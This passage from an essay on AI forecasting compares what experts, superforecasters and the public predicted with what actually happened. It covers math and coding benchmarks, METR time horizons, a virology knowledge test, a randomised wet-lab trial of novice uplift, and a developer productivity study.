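Younger mathematicians already expect the change to affect their careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The sample averages fewer than five people per institution, and if worried people were more likely to respond, the true share is lower. Respondents also reported only the direction of the change, not its size, so a slight doubt counted as much as a decision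 to leave. On the other hand, almost all answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and so before the Riemann proof as well.

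## AI specialists forecasting AI benchmarks

AI researchers and professional forecasters have often made numerical predictions about AI progress, usually of benchmark scores, while mathematicians rarely made such predictions about what AI would do in their field. The forecasts made in 2021 were much too low. Many later ones were also too low, but some groups came close and a few predicted scores that were too high.

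### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks test language models, and Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* describes them:

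- MATH consists of problems from contests for strong American high-school students, who must produce the answer themselves. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. The best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out in January 2021.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, some at professional level. Guessing scores 25%, and GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020.

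"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and that if this continued, substantial progress would need "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale".

The other two benchmarks covered recognising actions in videos and classifying images that someone has altered to fool the model. The first results came in a year later:

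| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range the forecasters had given a 90% chance. The MATH score came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text that Google published one day before the deadline. If Minerva had come out a few days later, the best published score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. Timing explains only part of the error, because the same forecasters expected only 21% by June 2023, when the best score was about 70%.

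Weak incentives might also have played a part, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each forecast. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its members gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50% in 2026, and Minerva reached that level in 2022.

These forecasters were mostly generalists, and there is much less evidence about what AI researchers expected. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the contest's forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprised him, and that his own range might not have reached 50%. He believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress, but they had not written down forecasts that could confirm this.

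He did better the next year. In July 2022 he published forecasts for June 2023, based on past trends and on specific improvements he expected, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at his 66th percentile. Over many questions, a good forecaster's results should be spread evenly from the 1st percentile to the 99th. Two results near the middle are a good sign, but they are too few to judge his forecasting.

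Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated performance on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%. Specialist knowledge helped him because he knew which existing ideas nobody had yet combined.

### Benchmarks and other measures of progress

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) used the same percentile method to look for bias in 69 forecasts by Metaculus users. Across all the questions, the results were spread evenly, so there was no overall bias. But the forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

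This could mean that AI does better on tests than in the real world, but Prieto doubted that the evidence was strong enough to show this. One of the computing measures tracked supercomputers that mostly run physical simulations and have little to do with AI. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers in 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach practical milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 answers were fairly accurate overall, but the researchers expected progress too early in games and robotics and too late in language and programming. For example, they thought AI would write simple sorting algorithms in Python around 2026, but it did so in 2021. The mid-2022 answers were less accurate. The researchers thought it would take years for AI to write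 a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

### What language researchers believed about scaling

A survey from May and June 2022 gives some idea of why specialists might have expected slow progress. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models have since transformed. Each had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues.

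Only 17% of survey respondents agreed that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, would be sufficient to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and predicted agreement. Someone who had asked a few researchers what the field believed could easily have concluded that it was evenly split.

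A researcher could have rejected that statement and still expected very fast progress, because it covers every important problem and allows no new techniques. Later models benefited from new training methods as well as scale.

Half the respondents also thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure based on linguistic theory, and about as many thought that some would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Today's leading language models have neither. Many of these researchers seem to have treated their field's own tools as requirements, as Litt did in mathematics and Dueben did in weather.

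Sixty-one percent of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science from the past 50 years. This surprised Michael and colleagues, since even the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to do so.

Only about 5% of the researchers who qualified took the survey. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the sampling bias would have to be enormous to hide a majority in favour of scaling.

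### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, AI specialists and generalists answered the same questions. The tournament had 169 participants. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its forum summary, but 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in its September 2025 announcement of the accuracy results.

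By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. (QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.)

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
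| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' errors on the benchmarks were unremarkable, since they gave the actual results a 20% to 45% chance and events with those odds happen often. The superforecasters did worse, giving only a 5% chance in the first stage of the tournament that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were forecasting. They later raised their estimates, but not enough.

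Steinhardt concluded in 2023 that the experts had done quite well, which surprised him given his earlier impression of his colleagues. He suggested two reasons. Researchers who agree to register forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't, and people probably think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark. If he was right, specialists forecast better than their informal comments suggest.

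The experts may have been more accurate on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general. They also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and that made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 for the superforecasters. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated carbon capture. The superforecasters forecast 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the experts forecast nearly twice as much.

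The typical member of each group failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation. The institute notes that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and climate, so they do not show that extrapolation would have beaten the forecasters on AI alone. On MATH in 2021, extrapolation would have been a poor guide because scores were low and barely rose with model size.

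Both groups in the tournament expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this baffling and predicted in 2023 that a run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament report noted that the experts had started with a much higher estimate and lowered it after discussion with the other participants. The discussion probably made their estimate worse.

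### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose forecast about the Millennium problems was too low, began in June 2025. Its regular surveys let researchers track changes in expert opinion and check short-term forecasts as they come due. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

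The panel asks each forecaster for several percentiles instead of a single number. For example, a forecaster gives a median, a 75th percentile, and a 25th percentile, which is the value they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below. These answers make it possible to separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts and disagreement for 51%, so the "median expert" represents a very divided group.

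Computer scientists and economists on the panel gave similar forecasts, so knowing how AI systems work does not seem to have given the computer scientists a distinctive view of how fast those systems would improve.

In one early benchmark forecast, made in November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% a few weeks after the survey closed.

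This miss is less significant than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that scores 33% on a set this small could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to a model solving two problems. They were wrong about the recorded score, but the result provides little evidence of how much better the models had become at programming.

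The panel has also forecast when AI will overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Forecasting is the superforecasters' field, so in this case the specialists expected AI to overtake them sooner than outsiders did.

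### Forecasting the time horizon

Benchmarks such as MATH stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure without a fixed maximum, called the time horizon:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and METR uses the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
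3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the task's length in human time and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length at which p(t) is 0.8, which works out to h / 4^(1/b). It is always shorter, because a model has to be more reliable to reach it. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These are times for people, and the model itself may finish much faster.

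On 20 April 2026, when LEAP began its eighth survey, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, about 8.4 months later. The implied doubling time is

8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 8.4 / 1.18 ≈ 7.1 months

This is almost exactly METR's original estimate of the long-run trend, a doubling every seven months. But progress had recently been faster. GPT-5 had come out roughly 8.4 months before the survey, and the longest 80% horizon had since grown from 25 minutes to 90, a factor of 3.6. The same growth over the rest of 2026 would have taken it to about 5.4 hours. METR revised its tasks between the two measurements, so the comparison is rough, but the experts appear to have expected a slowdown.

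On 8 May, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, the record was already close to the year-end forecasts of the experts (3.4 hours), the superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours). The record rises in jumps because it changes only when METR tests a better model, so its apparent doubling in 18 days doesn't mean the horizon doubled that quickly.

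The panel's longer forecast was even more cautious. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon grew from the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts' two medians imply that the doubling time would lengthen to about three years. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

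*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, took up a large share of spending on computing. Companies can increase a small budget item very quickly, but a large one can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

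Even people very close to the time-horizon measure have underestimated how fast it would rise. In January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress was speeding up. By early March the record was about 12 hours, and she already considered her prediction much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

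The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the best models. This was true even after METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in January. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so forecasters can trust the growth rate more than the horizons themselves.

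Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizon still kept growing quickly after it passed half an hour, where a forecaster who noticed this difference might reasonably have expected slower growth.

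METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warning that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Forecasts of the time horizon mostly concern tasks with a clear test of success, and a forecaster who expected slow progress on open-ended research may have been right about that.

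### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters and the public did. The leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it a little.

The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, also overestimated the pace of AI progress. It described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and later revised the figure to about 75%. Both work at the organisation that produced the scenario, so they were reporting an error in their own side's forecasts.

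The best counterexample to the pattern of underestimates is a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which asked 421 people to forecast how AI would change during 2025. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

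Their median forecasts for benchmark scores at the end of 2025 were quite good:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

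Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it based that judgment on a result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%.

The respondents had an advantage over Steinhardt's forecasters because OpenAI's o3 model had just shown how quickly scores could rise. It raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. AI Digest added these scores to the survey several weeks after it opened, so some people answered without them.

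Respondents who explained their forecasts often relied on recent trends and guesses about which benchmarks companies would try hardest to improve on. For SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start climbing, but this time scores stopped short of it. For Cybench, many respondents apparently relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extrapolating the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

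Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate overall, so enthusiasm about AI does not explain the good results.

The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents took the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date, and multiplied it by the two- or threefold growth of earlier years. Epoch AI puts the true starting point at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. Trend extrapolation had worked well for several of the benchmarks but failed for revenue because growth sped up.

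The specialists overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and only about 0.6% did. So even a group that forecast test scores well was unreliable about AI's effects outside the tests, overestimating some and underestimating others.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for computer security and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. The median was only 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, a category that OpenAI's rules would move to "high" if a model gave meaningful help to people with basic training. Many respondents doubted that a model could devise a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also did not expect models to give novices meaningful help,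 and according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 appears to have done so before the end of the year.

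## Virology test scores and laboratory help

Specialists in biology and biosecurity have made more detailed forecasts than AI Digest's respondents about what language models can do in their field. Models matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than the specialists expected, but a randomised trial later found that models helped beginners in a laboratory far less than the specialists had forecast.

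### A test score expected after 2030

The test forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

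The institute asked when AI would reach several capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, months after the survey and more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

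The nonprofit SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention, helped create the test. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322.

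SecureBio then gave virologists questions matched to their own specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because those scores cover different sets of questions, it is fairer to compare o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist answered, and on those o3 beat 94% of them. The forecasters had been asked about a top team, a higher standard than a typical individual, but a separate comparison with teams showed that o3 had met that standard too.

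A score of 22.1% seems very low for specialists tested in their own field. One reason is that the "correct" answer is whatever a few virologists agreed on, so an expert who disagrees with them loses marks. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contain traces of that consensus, scattered across papers, online forums and patents. Virologists usually learn this kind of thing from colleagues, so they may have assumed that very little of it was written down.

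The forecasters also probably had no published scores to extrapolate from. When the experts said "after 2030", models had already outscored the median virologist. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to do so, but SecureBio discovered this only when it tested the models about a year later.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the results should not have been surprising, because models had been improving steadily in every science people had tested them on. GPT-4o scored at the 53rd percentile among the virologists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 75th and o1 at the 89th. This argument is easier to make after seeing the scores, and SecureBio's own staff say they did not expect models to have overtaken experts so early.

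Models have since improved further. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an OpenAI model released to selected organisations in June scored about 54% on the virology test and beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

The scores had little immediate effect on virologists' work. After finishing the test, SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model this good would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work.

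### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of the time. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

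For eight weeks, the participants worked alone, with minimal instructions and low-risk materials, on five tasks that represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. These are the median forecasts:

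| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The percentages in the last row represent only five of the 76 participants without language models and four of the 77 with them. Chance easily explains the difference between the groups, but the result is still clear enough to reject the main forecast. If each participant with language models had a 27% chance of success, about 21 of them should have succeeded, and the probability of four or fewer successes would be about one in a million. With the superforecasters' forecast of 16%, that probability would be about 0.4%.

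The forecast for the internet-only group was more accurate. If the true success rate were 12%, five or fewer people in a group of 76 would succeed about 9% of the time. The median forecaster may therefore have been roughly right about beginners without AI, though the virologists' forecast of 30% was far too high.

The trial is less informative about how much the models helped. The success rate with a language model was 0.79 times the rate without one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts of 27% and 12% imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval. So although the forecasters were definitely wrong about how many people would succeed with a language model, the main result does not quite rule out that models more than double a beginner's chances.

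Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

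### Virologists and superforecasters

The virologists made the largest errors although they knew the most about laboratory work. But most of their error concerned beginners, not AI. Their two medians, 30% and 40%, imply that language models would multiply success by 1.33, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. On this measure the virologists expected a smaller effect from AI, and one closer to Hong and colleagues' later estimate. (The median for each question may come from a different person, so these ratios are only a rough guide to what anyone believed.)

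An expert who has done something hundreds of times can easily forget how hard it was to learn. This could explain why virologists overrated people with no training, but the survey did not test it. The trial's designers made a similar mistake despite consulting experts and running a pilot.

The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the domain experts, on both forecasts. None of the four differences was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the group with language models. Its p-value was 0.065, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 6.5% of the time if the groups did not really differ.

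Parry and colleagues also bootstrapped the results, repeatedly drawing new samples from the actual forecasters, with some people counted more than once and others left out. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. They call this ordering robust, but it may have changed in almost a quarter of the samples. It's reasonable to think superforecasters did better here, but 17 virologists forecasting one trial is too little evidence to conclude that superforecasters usually would.

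### Why test scores and laboratory results differed

Experts underestimated test scores in one survey and overestimated laboratory success in another, and the published results don't show whether anyone made both errors. The second survey took place after the virology test results came out, so experts who had just learned that models could outscore virologists might have raised their expectations of practical help too far. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the trial implied less risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

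Answering a question about an experiment is much easier than carrying one out. In the virology test, an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and described them in technical language. A beginner has to do all of that before a model can help, and may not notice when its answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to copy from a demonstration than to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

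Novices can do well with a language model when the whole task is written. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Active Site's laboratory study found no gain close to this size, but it used different people and tasks, so the difficulty of bench work may not be the only reason the results differ.

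Requiring success on three tasks also lowers the final result considerably. If the tasks were independent, a 27% chance of completing all three would require about a 65% chance on each one:

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.27

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 69% of the participants with language models succeeded at growing cells, but only 16% and 18% succeeded at the other two core tasks. If success on each task were independent, about 2% would have completed all three. The actual figure was 5.2%, probably because people who did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A forecaster who correctly predicted the success rate on the easiest task could still have greatly overestimated how many participants would complete all three.

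The results for individual tasks do show some signs that the models helped. Participants with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 55% of the internet-only group succeeded. That difference just missed statistical significance in the full sample but reached it among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. Participants with models also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

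How people used the models may also matter. Forty percent of participants with access to them never uploaded an image, although images can help diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have changed much. During the trial, participants with language models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped. The participants without models made the same mistake as the forecasters, even though they were doing the laboratory work themselves.

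Some of the overestimate may be unrelated to AI. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters generally expect larger effects than social science experiments find. If the people predicting this trial had the same tendency, they might also have overestimated the effect of a textbook or training video.

### How forecasters revised their views

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one, having learned the results. Parry and colleagues asked them again how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

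This is a small change for a result that surprised most of the forecasters, but it may be sensible. The trial tested beginners working alone, so a forecaster who worries mainly about trained scientists or laboratory accidents had little reason to revise their estimate. The forecasters did treat the trial as relevant. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of participants succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median forecaster put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%.

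Parry and colleagues also examined the fifth of respondents who had predicted the trial best, a group of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median outbreak estimate was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. People who were more realistic about beginners therefore saw somewhat less danger, but the outbreak forecasts varied so widely that a difference this small among 15 people may be due to chance.

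The forecasters changed their predictions about future trials much more. They expected 7% of participants with language models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77.

These forecasts are close to the 2025 result and leave little room for better models to make a difference. Seven percent is about what participants achieved in 2025 without any language models. The forecasters had learned that they overestimated the models of mid-2025, but this is only weak evidence about how much the next models would improve, and they might have underestimated those.

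### Evidence about newer models

A reanalysis of the trial gives a reason to expect more from newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with researchers at SecureBio and RAND to study the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

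Their best evidence comes from a planning step that participants could complete entirely on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people with language models had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41%. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had got the planning step right, which put the success rate at 21% and made practical skill seem to be the main problem.

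That 41% may overstate how well beginners in general would do with good advice, because those who found a workable plan may also have been more careful or capable in the laboratory. The reanalysis still weakens the claim that AI cannot help because laboratory skill has to be learned by practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and respond better to badly written requests. They conclude that later trials could find a larger effect.

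Newer trials have not yet settled this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a study in which novices wrote plans with help from one of two models. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the sample was too small to show much either way, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. As of November 2026, Reflection's laboratory trials were at an early stage.

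Laboratory trials are difficult to repeat as often as companies release models. Righetti puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, and four people spent more than a year setting it up and running it. AI companies released four leading models during the trial. He proposes running such trials about twice a year but warns that they may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools built around a model. Active Site intends to repeat its study, which would test the forecasters' figure of 7%.

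## Programming and radiology, where forecasts were too high

Forecasts about AI had also been too high before the laboratory trial with beginners. Earlier in 2025, economists, machine learning experts and programmers all predicted that AI tools would make the experienced programmers in one study faster, but the tools made them slower. In radiology, a leading AI researcher said in 2016 that people should stop training new specialists, but the United States now has more radiologists than it had then.

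### The METR trial

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, ran its trial between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the procedure:

1. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average.
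2. They estimated how long each task would take them with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. They did the work, usually recording their screens, and reported how long it took.

The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. They had defined every task before the coin flip, so they could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

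METR also described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The table applies each group's average to a task that takes an hour without AI:

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
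| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** | **71 minutes** |

The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been slight, but a speed-up as large as those forecast is very unlikely.

The developers knew the work best and made the smallest error, but they still got the direction of AI's effect wrong. They judged reasonably well which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged AI specifically, and using it for months barely changed their minds. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

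The experts had some basis for optimism. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster on tasks that the researchers chose. The lower figure comes from *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), in which 96 Google engineers were given the same assignment. The experts forecast a speedup in the middle of this range for METR's trial, so they may have assumed that real projects would be similar.

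Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects extremely well, so there was less for AI to add. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Because the study included so few developers, these explanations are tentative. Several would not apply to someone starting a small program from scratch.

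### Programming in 2026

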